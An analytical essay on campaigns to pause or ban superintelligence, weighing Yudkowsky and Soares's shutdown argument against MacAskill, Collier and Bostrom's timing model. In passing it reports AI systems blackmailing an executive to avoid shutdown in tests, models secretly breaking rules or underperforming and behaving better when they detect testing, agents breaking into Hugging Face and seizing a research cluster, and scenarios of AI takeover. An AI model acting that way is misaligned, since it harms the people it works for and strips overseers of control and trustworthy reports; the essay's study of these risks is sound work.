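A second statement, published two months after the letter, is better evidence of which views on AI risk had become respectable. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. They included the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, and so avoided the institute's trouble with false names.

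The sentence did not call for a pause. People could treat AI risk as a global priority by stopping development, funding research, or trying to build AI more carefully than their competitors, so people who disagreed about which to do could all sign. Hinton, who had opposed a pause, signed it, and so did Amodei, who still saw little sense in slowing down. By the summer of 2023, the head of an AI company could say publicly that AI might cause human extinction, but it was still rare for someone at that level to ask for a slowdown.

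According to the introduction to the center's one-sentence statement, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, such as extinction. The center would have had less reason to write the statement if Tegmark's letter had already ended that reluctance.

### The prohibition proposed in 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to remain in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the work has "strong public buy-in". The introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

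Both conditions are necessary under the Statement, but not guaranteed to be sufficient. The first requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, which is a prediction about developers' conduct as well as a claim about what is technically possible. Proof that a careful laboratory could build it safely would not be enough if a careless one was likely to build it first.

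Russell, who signed, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. He is right that the prohibition differs from an ordinary ban, since it could be lifted if both conditions were met, but until then it would forbid the work completely.

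The signatories were more varied than in 2023. Hinton and Bengio signed alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included Prince Harry, former Irish president Mary Robinson and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Future of Life Institute reported in its newsletter that some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

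Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI* counted more than 800 public figures among the signatories at the launch. The institute soon had almost 65,000 signatures. By 26 July 2026 the count was 71,390, including 5,000 from the same petition by the campaign group Ekō, so most people signed early. That is more than twice as many as signed the 2023 letter, but because people choose whether to sign, the totals cannot show what share of the public agrees.

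The introduction also explains that the names are meant to create "common knowledge" that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. This means that each of them knows the others object, and knows that the others know it. The names can create this knowledge even if no government acts on the text.

A coalition of unions, faith groups and political figures from both parties repeated the Statement's two conditions in a declaration of March 2026, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, cites the Statement as a sign of political momentum and points to the British bill that the MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. But Miotti campaigns for such bills, and the Hugging Face attack that July may have done more to persuade legislators than the Statement had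 the previous autumn.

### How each limit would work in practice

The 2023 letter defined its pause by a length of time, six months, and a model, GPT-4. The time limit is easy to enforce because everyone knows when six months are over, but a company could comply by waiting until then and changing nothing.

The institute suggested expressing the GPT-4 limit as a compute threshold, but OpenAI had not published the model's training compute, so outsiders did not know exactly what the limit was.

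A compute limit also loosens over time as developers learn to get more from the same hardware. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. After six months, a model trained at the limit would be as capable as one that needed 1.4 times as much computation at the start, and after three years, eight times as much. This loosening is tolerable in a short pause but not in a prohibition that may last for decades.

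The 2025 Statement would prohibit a capability instead, so better algorithms do not weaken it. It is also easier to support, because nobody would have to give up an existing product, and a signatory such as the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt can oppose superintelligence and still ask for AI tools that cure diseases. The 2023 pause would have immediately interrupted the leading companies' next training runs. That made agreement harder to get, although a breach would have been easier to identify.

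Enforcing the prohibition would be harder. The Statement's description of superintelligence would exclude a system that surpassed everyone at science and hacking but remained poor at a few ordinary tasks, though it might be just as dangerous. As with other capability limits, an inspector who tests the finished model can find a violation only after the system has been built.

A working law would therefore have to forbid something earlier, such as training runs above a certain size or AI systems that carry out AI research without people. Such a law would bring back the measurement problems of 2023 and cover some systems that are not superintelligent. A signatory who wanted to stop only superintelligence might not support it. The Statement leaves the choice of what to forbid to others and names no country, agency or penalty.

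### Whether anyone can measure "strong public buy-in"

Pollsters can measure support for building superintelligence, but someone must first decide what level counts as strong. If a law required 60 percent, a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people that found 61 percent support would not settle the matter, because the margin of error is about three percentage points either way. A larger sample, or several polls over a year, would resolve the uncertainty cheaply.

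Which question is asked, and of whom, matters more. People may support building a superintelligence that cures cancer and oppose one that takes their job, even though the same system could do both. The institute's 2025 poll covered only Americans, but a loss of control would endanger everyone. If the condition means worldwide support, somebody must decide whether a large majority in one country can make up for strong opposition in another.

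A referendum or a vote in parliament would give a clearer answer than a poll, because the question and the majority needed are fixed beforehand. Either would also give people a reason to study the subject before deciding, but it would bind only the country that held it. The Statement doesn't require a vote or specify a poll. A government that wanted to lift the prohibition could therefore pick the most favourable survey and say the condition was met, while one that wanted to keep the ban could always ask for more support.

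## The argument that only a shutdown is safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the six-month letter on the day it appeared. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (2023), an article for TIME magazine, he called a six-month pause better than nothing but argued for an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs. He wanted no exceptions for governments or armed forces, and was willing to have the ban enforced by military strikes. He proposed that governments close the big computing clusters, cap the computation anyone could use to train a model, and lower the cap as training became more efficient. He considered one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology, but would have dropped it if it complicated matters.

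Researchers took more than 60 years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023. Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe enough not to kill everyone could easily take half that long, or about 30 years. A six-month pause would cover about one sixtieth of that time.

Yudkowsky once wanted to build a superintelligence, and he founded the organisation now called MIRI in 2000 to do so, as Clara Collier recounts in *More Was Possible* (2025), a critical review of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book claims that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with knowledge like today's and "anything remotely like current techniques". *IABIED Book Review* quotes the sentence in full. Yudkowsky thinks survival is possible in principle, but that it would take "precision and preparation and new scientific insights", as he wrote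 in a passage of the TIME article that Futurism quotes.

### Six premises

Yudkowsky and Soares do not number their steps, but their argument needs roughly these six:

1. Developers can reach superintelligence with current methods or modest extensions of them.
2. Training does not let developers choose what an AI system ends up wanting.
3. A superintelligence with the wrong aims would kill or disempower everyone.
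4. Nobody could correct the first failure.
5. No method of making superintelligence safe will be ready before somebody builds it.
6. If only some developers or countries stop, the work moves elsewhere.

The first three premises are enough to show that AI is dangerous, even if they are uncertain. Someone who gives them probabilities of 80, 50 and 50 percent, each assuming the earlier ones are true, would put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, which is higher than any regulator would accept for a power station.

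The argument needs its last three premises to show that nothing short of a shutdown is safe. If people could recover from a first failure, they could learn to build superintelligence as they learned to build aircraft, partly through accidents. If a safety method were nearly ready, it would be enough to pause until it was finished. And if others would not take over the work when the leading companies halted, there would be no need to stop everyone. AI could still be very dangerous even if all three of these conditions held.

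The philosopher William MacAskill commented on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an essay by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. He says someone could logically put the chance of ruin at 10 percent and still think a global moratorium is the only useful remedy, but he knows nobody who holds both views.

Even if all six premises are true, they show only that everything short of a shutdown is unsafe. Whether a shutdown is safe depends on the effects of enforcing it and on the other dangers people would face in the meantime.

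### Building superintelligence and choosing its aims

The best support for the first premise is AI's progress so far. Collier, who rejects much of the book, agrees that the most compelling reason to expect extraordinarily advanced AI is that fairly advanced AI exists and keeps improving. The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic also supports the premise.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a different view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet. Those technologies took decades to transform the economy because firms, laws and habits had to change too. Narayanan and Kapoor care less about how clever a system is than about how much power people give it, which they think can be limited by ordinary means such as audits and restricted access. They would invest in defences that work whoever has the technology,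 rather than try to keep it out of people's hands.

Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run hospitals or banks, but a weaker reason to doubt that it can do harm, because an attack doesn't depend on the victim having adopted AI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though nobody there had put them to work. Better defences would have helped, though, and would help even if superintelligence never arrives.

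On the second premise, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, but the people it produced like sweetness and invented sweeteners with almost no energy. They argue that training similarly rewards good scores and produces whatever mixture of drives happened to earn them. Bensinger also argues for the premise without appealing to evolution. He says developers treat symptoms without understanding their causes, so a safeguard may work in English and fail when the user switches to Portuguese. He cites OpenAI's admission in 2023 that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligent AI.

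MacAskill replies that engineers have tools evolution lacked. They can test a model, look inside it and train it again. Bensinger accepts this but doubts that the tools are good enough for companies racing each other. Collier points out that the leading models learn from human writing, and that their faults so far have had recognisable causes. Chatbots flatter people, for example, because people who are flattered keep using the product.

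She also points out that in 2006 Yudkowsky already expected AI to have alien values, though he thought programmers would write it by hand. He now cites the fact that nobody writes it by hand as evidence for the same conclusion. This suggests that the details of modern training matter less to his argument than the book implies, though the conclusion could still be right. But according to Bensinger, MIRI's worry has changed. Its researchers used to fear that an AI would get human values almost right and miss something important. They now expect an AI's aims to match what people want in training and diverge widely outside it.

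On the third premise, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a world full of flourishing people is not the most efficient way to satisfy most other aims, so a superintelligence pursuing those aims would not preserve such a world. MacAskill suggests that a misaligned AI might still dislike risk and prefer a deal with people to an attempt at takeover. Bensinger answers that such caution protects people only while seizing power is the riskier choice. An AI might decide that leaving people free to build a rival was riskier, and once it could be certain of winning, it would have no reason to keep its side of a deal.

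Collier writes that many safety researchers expect several competing AIs to become more capable over years, which would give people chances to catch them misbehaving. Those chances would make a takeover less likely but wouldn't rule it out. MacAskill calls the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, between 1 and 40 percent, and his own estimate is between 1 and 10 percent. Mowshowitz, in a sympathetic *Book Review*, would only add "probably" before "dies". All of these people think AI is dangerous, but most of them reject the claim that only a shutdown would help.

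### How well current models behave

Some evidence is reassuring. In September 2025, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, Collier described openly hostile behaviour as vanishingly rare. Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023, but developers have since become reasonably good at preventing that. Also in September 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that a new training method had reduced how often OpenAI's o3 model secretly broke rules or underperformed on purpose, from 13 percent of test runs to 0.4 percent.

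However, the researchers found that models sometimes recognised they were being tested and behaved better when they did, so some of that improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

Anthropic's June 2025 tests were more worrying. Sixteen models from several developers each acted as an office assistant with access to a company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the assistant down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other options and knew of no such case in real use.

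By 2026 there were real cases of other kinds. Besides the Hugging Face attack, 80,000 Hours mentions a hack in which a swarm of AI agents took over a research cluster at OpenAI, and complains that the public still has not heard the full story.

Optimists can point out that people discovered these faults and could work on them, while Bensinger can reply that a model which behaves well enough to keep its customers is not aligned in the way a superintelligence would have to be. Deciding between them requires knowing whether faults become rarer or more frequent as models grow more capable under the same training methods. The incidents of 2026 were more serious than those of 2025, which counts somewhat against the optimists. But developers had also given their agents longer jobs and more access, so the models' aims may not have become worse.

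### Is there only one try?

Yudkowsky argued in TIME that people normally learn from engineering disasters because somebody survives them. Bensinger illustrates the difficulty of testing AI with the example of a general who receives one new soldier a day and eventually has enough to stage a coup. However slowly his army grows, tests of his loyalty while he is weak are a poor guide to what he will do once he could win.

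Collier thinks the "one try" premise depends on a fast takeoff, in which AI goes suddenly from below human ability to far above it. With gradual progress, people would get several attempts. She complains that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in its introduction and never defends the idea. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, yet models have spent years in that range.

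Yudkowsky told her that his argument does not need a fast takeoff. Bensinger agrees, and points out that in the book's disaster story AI stalls at around human level before things go wrong. He also thinks nobody should count on gradual progress. Paul Christiano, who did the most to popularise the idea that progress will be gradual, gave a sudden takeoff a 30 percent chance in 2018.

The example of the general does show that slow growth cannot remove the moment when a takeover first becomes possible. But Yudkowsky also has to rule out earlier failed attempts that would warn people. A disloyal general may move too early, or confide in the wrong officer, and lose his command. The Hugging Face attack was arguably such a warning, since people noticed it and OpenAI contained the agents. More gradual progress would bring more warnings, unless the models first learned to hide their aims. Almost by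 definition, nobody can undo a successful takeover, but it is much less certain that people would get no warning of one.

### Could a safety method be ready in time?

A MIRI co-founder announced on April Fools' Day 2022, ostensibly as a joke, that the organisation's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve alignment. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) opens with this announcement.

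MacAskill proposes instead that AI do much of the work of aligning and controlling AI. People would first align or control a model slightly below human level. That model would help them align one at human level, which would help with the next, and so on. A vast amount of AI labour could be available for this. He adds that researchers could gain time by restricting what models can do, or even by making deals with misaligned ones.

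Bensinger expects basically nothing from this plan if companies are racing. The AI might be as stumped as the researchers, be confidently wrong, visibly make no progress, or see that helping is against its interests. He thinks an AI too limited to notice that its aims differ from ours is probably too limited to solve alignment.

This last claim matters most in the dispute over whether only a shutdown is safe, and neither side has much evidence about it. A model could be excellent at a narrow technical job, such as finding hidden faults in another model, without ever reflecting on its own aims. But somebody would have to check its work, and that may be the hardest part when the checkers couldn't do the work themselves.

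MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring three to five years of progress at current rates. He gives a much larger acceleration a 10 to 20 percent chance. Even on his best guess, a company would have to make several years' worth of safety decisions in one year, so he wants ways to slow that period down.

MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that all of this work together would be insufficient. One person who replied asked why anyone should be confident that it would be enough, and doubted that it would bring the risk of a takeover down to "a comfortable 0.1%". Some of the disagreement is therefore about what "safe" means. If it means a risk of one in a thousand, hardly any policy qualifies, and even a shutdown may not. A combination of smaller measures could qualify if "safe" means the lowest risk anyone can realistically achieve.

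### Would it help to stop only some developers?

MacAskill objects to the book's proposal partly because stopping the leading companies would give slower ones time to catch up, so there might be more competitors when work resumed. But Yudkowsky could use the same reasoning to argue that a halt must include everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring, while companies train frontier models on tens of thousands. Collier traces this limit to their belief that an AI able to improve its own code would need little hardware. If large models continue to need large clusters, governments could set the limit much higher and leave most chip owners alone.

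A partial stop can also gain some time without shifting AI development elsewhere. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a company that is ahead can pause to take extra precautions and resume when a competitor catches up, though he thinks such leads last only a few months. He also suggests that the United States and China could suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the data centres are idle, but they might not agree to this.

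Another partial stop would cover only some kinds of AI. MacAskill mentions banning models trained for long tasks or models that act very independently. Bensinger says MIRI's concern is the race to superintelligence, and that self-driving cars and AI for particular medical problems are separate issues. Their positions on this are closer than the limit of eight chips suggests.

If the leaders alone stop, they can gain months but probably not decades. Whether months are enough depends on how close researchers are to a safety method.

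### What waiting costs

Delay would also mean more deaths if a safe superintelligence would cure diseases and slow ageing. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom compares building superintelligence with risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and tries to work out when people alive today should want it built.

He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that without it, people have 40 more years to live on average. If all goes well, everyone's risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old today, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching increases people's expected lifespan whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would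 be 33 percent.

In practice people can also wait while research makes the launch safer. Let p be the risk of catastrophe today, and g the share of the remaining risk that research removes each year, so that the risk declines at a continuous rate r = −ln(1 − g). Let m₀ = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 the rate after a successful one. The delay that maximises expected lifespan is

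t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

Suppose the risk today is 50 percent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Launching immediately gives people an expected 700 years, because they have an even chance of 1,400 years or none. Waiting five years raises the expectation to about 875 years. It peaks at about 910 years with a delay of 9.4 years, then falls to about 813 with a delay of 20 years.

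The first year of waiting reduces the risk by five percentage points, while about 2.5 percent of people die before they can benefit. After nine years the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. Another year would reduce it by only about two points, and the deaths during that year would cancel the gain.

The table gives the best delay for other cases in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Share of risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
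|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | None | None | None | Never launch |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Long delays are best when the initial risk is high and research is slow but still makes progress. A short wait is enough if research is very fast. If research achieves nothing, waiting only leads to more deaths, unless the risk is so high that nobody should ever launch.

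Yudkowsky's assumptions match the last column. With a 99 percent risk and research that removes 1 percent of it a year, the best delay is 35.5 years, close to the 30 or more he suggested in TIME. If he is right about the risk, the model therefore gives no reason to reject a long shutdown. Bostrom reaches shorter delays mainly because he considers lower risks and faster research.

The best delay also depends on how much people value the distant future. If the initial risk is 50 percent and research removes 1 percent of it each year, discounting each later year by 3 percent raises the best delay from zero to 29 years, because the centuries after a successful launch count for much less. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, the best delay falls back to zero. Nobody knows how good that life would be, so policymakers should not rely on any single figure from the model.

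### What the model leaves out

Bostrom's death rate is too high for the near future. To get an average of 40 remaining years from a constant rate, he assumes that 2.5 percent of people die every year. The 170,000 daily deaths are only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year, since most people are far from old. Using 0.75 percent in the example above roughly doubles the best delay to 20 years and lowers the risk at launch from 19 to 6 percent. A realistic answer is between these two results, because today's population will die faster as it ages.

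The model also counts only people who are already alive. Anyone who cares whether there are future generations should be willing to wait longer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) considers the survival of humanity as a whole. In it, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would no longer reduce the risk from AI by more than the risk that other dangers add in a year. If those dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, the best delay in the paper's example is about 38 years, and the risk at launch is just under 1 percent. Binder was still surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent, and worried that selfish developers would accept much more.

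Bostrom's reasoning implies that old and sick people should usually want an earlier launch than the young, because they are less likely to survive a delay. But Olle Häggström, writing at 58 in *Full speed ahead*, worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. He calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Older people may also prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake, though Bostrom expects young people's concern for their parents to roughly balance this.

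Most importantly, in the model, people can simply choose the launch date. In practice, a pause might drive research underground or into military programmes, and the authority enforcing it might become oppressive. Bostrom lists these dangers himself and says his calculations do not support any particular policy on their own.

### A pause near human level

Many people who oppose an immediate shutdown want a pause or slowdown later, when models are close to human ability. In Bostrom's version, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", developers would move quickly until they had such a system, then stop briefly before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at that point because researchers could study the actual system. In one of his scenarios, research removes risk at 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent for the following year, and much less after that.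 The best length for the pause is then 1.3 years if the system starts with a 20 percent risk, and 6.3 years if it starts with an 80 percent risk. He chose those rates to illustrate the idea, and nobody has measured them.

Rob Wiblin, the host of 80,000 Hours, thinks that unless development slows when AI is near human level, companies will more likely than not build a superintelligence that is misaligned and able to hide it. MacAskill wants to try many measures at once, including ways to slow development during the most dangerous period.

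They think the shutdown camp is far too certain, both that everyone would die and that only a shutdown could prevent it. Bostrom adds that a pause can come too early. If nothing bad happens, people may conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse a later one that would be useful.

He also fears that an international ban would never end, because a world authority with no competitors could put off lifting it year after year. Yudkowsky and Soares apparently want superintelligence eventually. Bostrom notes that they suggest using genetic engineering to produce exceptionally intelligent researchers who could make it safe, which would take decades.

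Supporters of a shutdown think a later pause depends on people recognising the right moment and being able to act on it. Bensinger asks what result would convince optimists that AI was failing to solve alignment, how early they would see it, and how much time governments would then have. He doubts that gradual progress helps much, comparing it to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. He notes that companies often abandon safety promises when they become inconvenient. These are good objections to waiting until the last moment to prepare, but weaker ones to a pause that governments have planned, with the monitoring already in place.

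MacAskill would accept much of that preparation. Bensinger first read him as opposing the monitoring of computing power and wanting governments to stand aside. MacAskill said he held neither view and called the option to slow AI development "extremely valuable". After this reply and a similar account of MacAskill's views from another researcher, Bensinger said the two sides seemed to agree on most of what MIRI cared about. Some of the remaining disagreement is about presentation. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* describes moderates who want to keep the trust of industry and government, while MIRI believes the public is tired of cautious language.

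The difference in timing may also be shrinking. If AI can replace a company's researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project thinks likely, anyone who wants to pause near human level needs governments to be ready within about a year. Yudkowsky would stop immediately and probably not resume for decades, while Bostrom's pause might start next year and end a year or two later. To agree on how long a pause should last, they would need to agree on what evidence would show that it is safe to resume. Neither Bensinger nor MacAskill proposes a test that the other would obviously accept.

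## The objection that calls to stop delay work on safety

Many people who think AI is dangerous also think that campaigns to stop it delay work that would make it safer. They can mean at least three things by this. Some believe that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Others believe that demanding a ban makes it harder to pass modest rules. Some AI researchers think that a pause would damage safety even if it were exactly what campaigners asked for. Each objection needs its own evidence, because one could be right and the others wrong.

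### Extinction and present harms

On 31 March 2023, days after the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues published a reply on the website of Gebru's research institute (DAIR 2023). They had written "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. They agreed that AI-generated content should carry a watermark, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed such proposals. They worried about exploited workers, data taken without permission, synthetic media, and the power AI gives to a few companies. They wanted the law to make those companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also argued that calling software a powerful mind hides who is responsible for it.

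In June 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. A House of Lords committee later warned that exaggerated fears about humanity's survival must not distract policymakers from problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee did not rule out a catastrophe. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites researchers who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

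Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told Vox in 2023 that when companies ask for regulation, they ask for rules on artificial general intelligence or on models above some threshold, which excludes everything they already sell. Her complaint is more specific than a claim about attention and easier to check, because anyone can read a bill and see which products it covers.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the distraction happens to individual readers. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to report only those the results supported.

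Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be, though not every experiment included all three ratings.

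Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about it. Their rating of AI's capability to cause extinction rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. Their ratings of present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, though the June increase could be chance. If people had only a fixed amount of worry, their ratings of present harms should have fallen.

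One result from May points the other way. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for testing many hypotheses, the p-value was 0.051, so close to the usual limit of 0.05 that it would be unreasonable to ignore the result. But in June, with a larger sample, the same rating was 0.11 points higher. The uncorrected p-value for that estimate, 0.45, implies a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in May looks unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

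The experiments measured people's opinions just after they had read five headlines. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but an editor has only one front page and a legislature can debate only so many bills. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out, the result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Months of alarming coverage may also affect people differently from a single reading. By 2024, many participants had probably seen such warnings before, so five more may have changed little. Hoes and Gilardi asked about petitions and AI policy in the earlier experiments, but tested the distraction hypothesis only on the three ratings. No independent team seems to have repeated their work yet.

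There is less evidence about legislatures. In autumn 2025, California adopted a safety law for the largest AI models and a law on companion chatbots, which are a present danger mainly to teenagers. Legislators can evidently deal with both kinds of harm in one session, but nobody knows what else they would have done without warnings about extinction.

Some people in AI safety worry, conversely, that everyday concerns will push extinction out of legislation altogether. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests instead that job losses and cyberattacks may get extinction onto the agenda, since they connect with the fear of losing control. That would fit the February experiment, in which reading about one danger raised concern about the other.

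### Demands for a ban and modest rules

The political objection is that people who demand a complete halt may end up with no restrictions at all. *Pausing AI might be good policy but it's bad politics*, a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum essay, recommends demanding instead that companies not release an unprecedentedly large model unless they can prove it is safe. One reader replied that this rule amounts to a pause if nobody yet knows how to prove that. This is a fair point, though the rule would still allow companies to train such models and use them internally. Another reader cited a survey in which 51 percent of people supported a pause on AI research and 70 percent supported regulation, so the milder demand was more popular, but not overwhelmingly.

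Campaigners often defend extreme demands by saying that they widen the Overton window, the range of policies that people consider acceptable to discuss. By 2024, tlevin was arguing in *tlevin's shortform* that the AI safety community relied on this idea too much. A radical proposal can also make its supporters and their allies look unreasonable. A small reform is hard to reverse once it has passed, and it makes the next step look smaller. Tlevin thought the more effective operators in Washington worked this way, but admitted knowing of little systematic evidence on either side.

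Gabriel Alfour, who devised the lobbying plan of the campaign group ControlAI, attacked this kind of caution in February 2026 in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*. He recalls that experts warned his group that politicians would not tolerate talk of extinction or binding regulation, and that some recommended focusing on current matters instead. In his view, most politicians have never heard of the danger, so the main task is to inform them. Respectability matters much less for informing politicians than for persuading people who already know the arguments and disagree.

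Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the influence of a movement's most extreme members on its moderates. That influence could help or hurt the moderates. Someone who hears a demand to close every large data centre may then find a rule about safety audits mild, or may decide that everyone who worries about AI is a crank.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one campaign group and then about a second, moderate group. The researchers varied the demands and methods of the first group but described the second the same way to everyone. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its members either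 marched peacefully or damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars. The other experiment had a similar design but concerned animal rights.

When one group used radical methods, average support for the moderate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment and, on a different scale, from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment. Both increases are small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation. Radical demands had no detectable effect on that support in either experiment.

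People who want to ban superintelligence mostly use petitions, open letters and peaceful marches, so the closest comparison is between peaceful groups with radical and moderate demands. In the climate experiment, support for the moderate group was 70.2 when the other group made a radical demand and 68.4 when it made a moderate one. The figures for animal rights were 5.12 and 4.90. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance, so this evidence gives little reason to think that campaigners for a ban will either make moderates look reasonable or discredit them.

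A group lost much more support when its demand was radical. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group was 4.46 when it wanted better conditions on farms and 2.53 when it wanted people to stop eating animals. A ban on superintelligence may not seem as radical to most people as giving up meat. One reader of the 2023 essay called even an indefinite pause a moderate position, given how worried the public is. But the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters prefer required safeguards to a ban when pollsters offer both.

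Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with AI campaigns. Simpson and colleagues also warn that their participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which made them more likely to contrast the two. In politics, opponents of a movement will try to persuade people that its moderates and radicals are the same group. The experiments measured public support, while the political objection is largely about legislators, who may refuse to meet a moderate campaigner because of something an ally said.

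Defenders of extreme demands often cite Extinction Rebellion, which called on Britain to reach net-zero emissions by 2025. Britain adopted a target of 2050 in 2019, and one reply to the 2023 essay credits such protests with bringing the milder target into the mainstream. But in October 2018, before the group's first big protests, ministers had already asked their climate advisers about a date for reaching net zero. The group therefore cannot have started the process, though it may have sped it up.

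#### The record in the states

California's SB 1047 was the kind of bill favored by people who make the political objection. It covered only very large or costly models and required safety protocols, annual outside audits, whistleblower protections and a way to shut a model down in an emergency. Few people were calling for a ban in 2024, yet AI companies fought the bill and the governor vetoed it. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* cites this as evidence that making a moderate request does not guarantee success.

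Over the next two years, calls for a ban became much louder. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* a month later, and Sanders and Casar have since proposed a federal ban. Modest laws still made progress. California's governor signed a new safety law for frontier models in September 2025, New York's signed one in December, and Illinois has also passed one. If demands for a ban reliably blocked smaller rules, one would expect modest laws to have succeeded in 2024 and failed afterwards.

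This is still weak evidence that the demands did no harm, and weaker evidence that they helped. California's second bill required less than the first because it did not mandate outside audits, which is what one would expect from tlevin's advice. The governor had also asked a group of experts for recommendations after vetoing the first bill, and Anthropic endorsed the second. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, before the book or the *Statement* appeared. AI became far more capable over this period, which gave legislators a reason to act regardless of what campaigners said.

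Nobody can observe what these states would have done without the calls for a ban. They might have passed stronger laws or none at all. Campaigners for a ban also mostly lobby national governments, so any damage might appear in Washington or London rather than in the states. A better test would take similar legislators, some of whom had heard from these campaigners and some of whom had not, and compare their later votes on modest bills.

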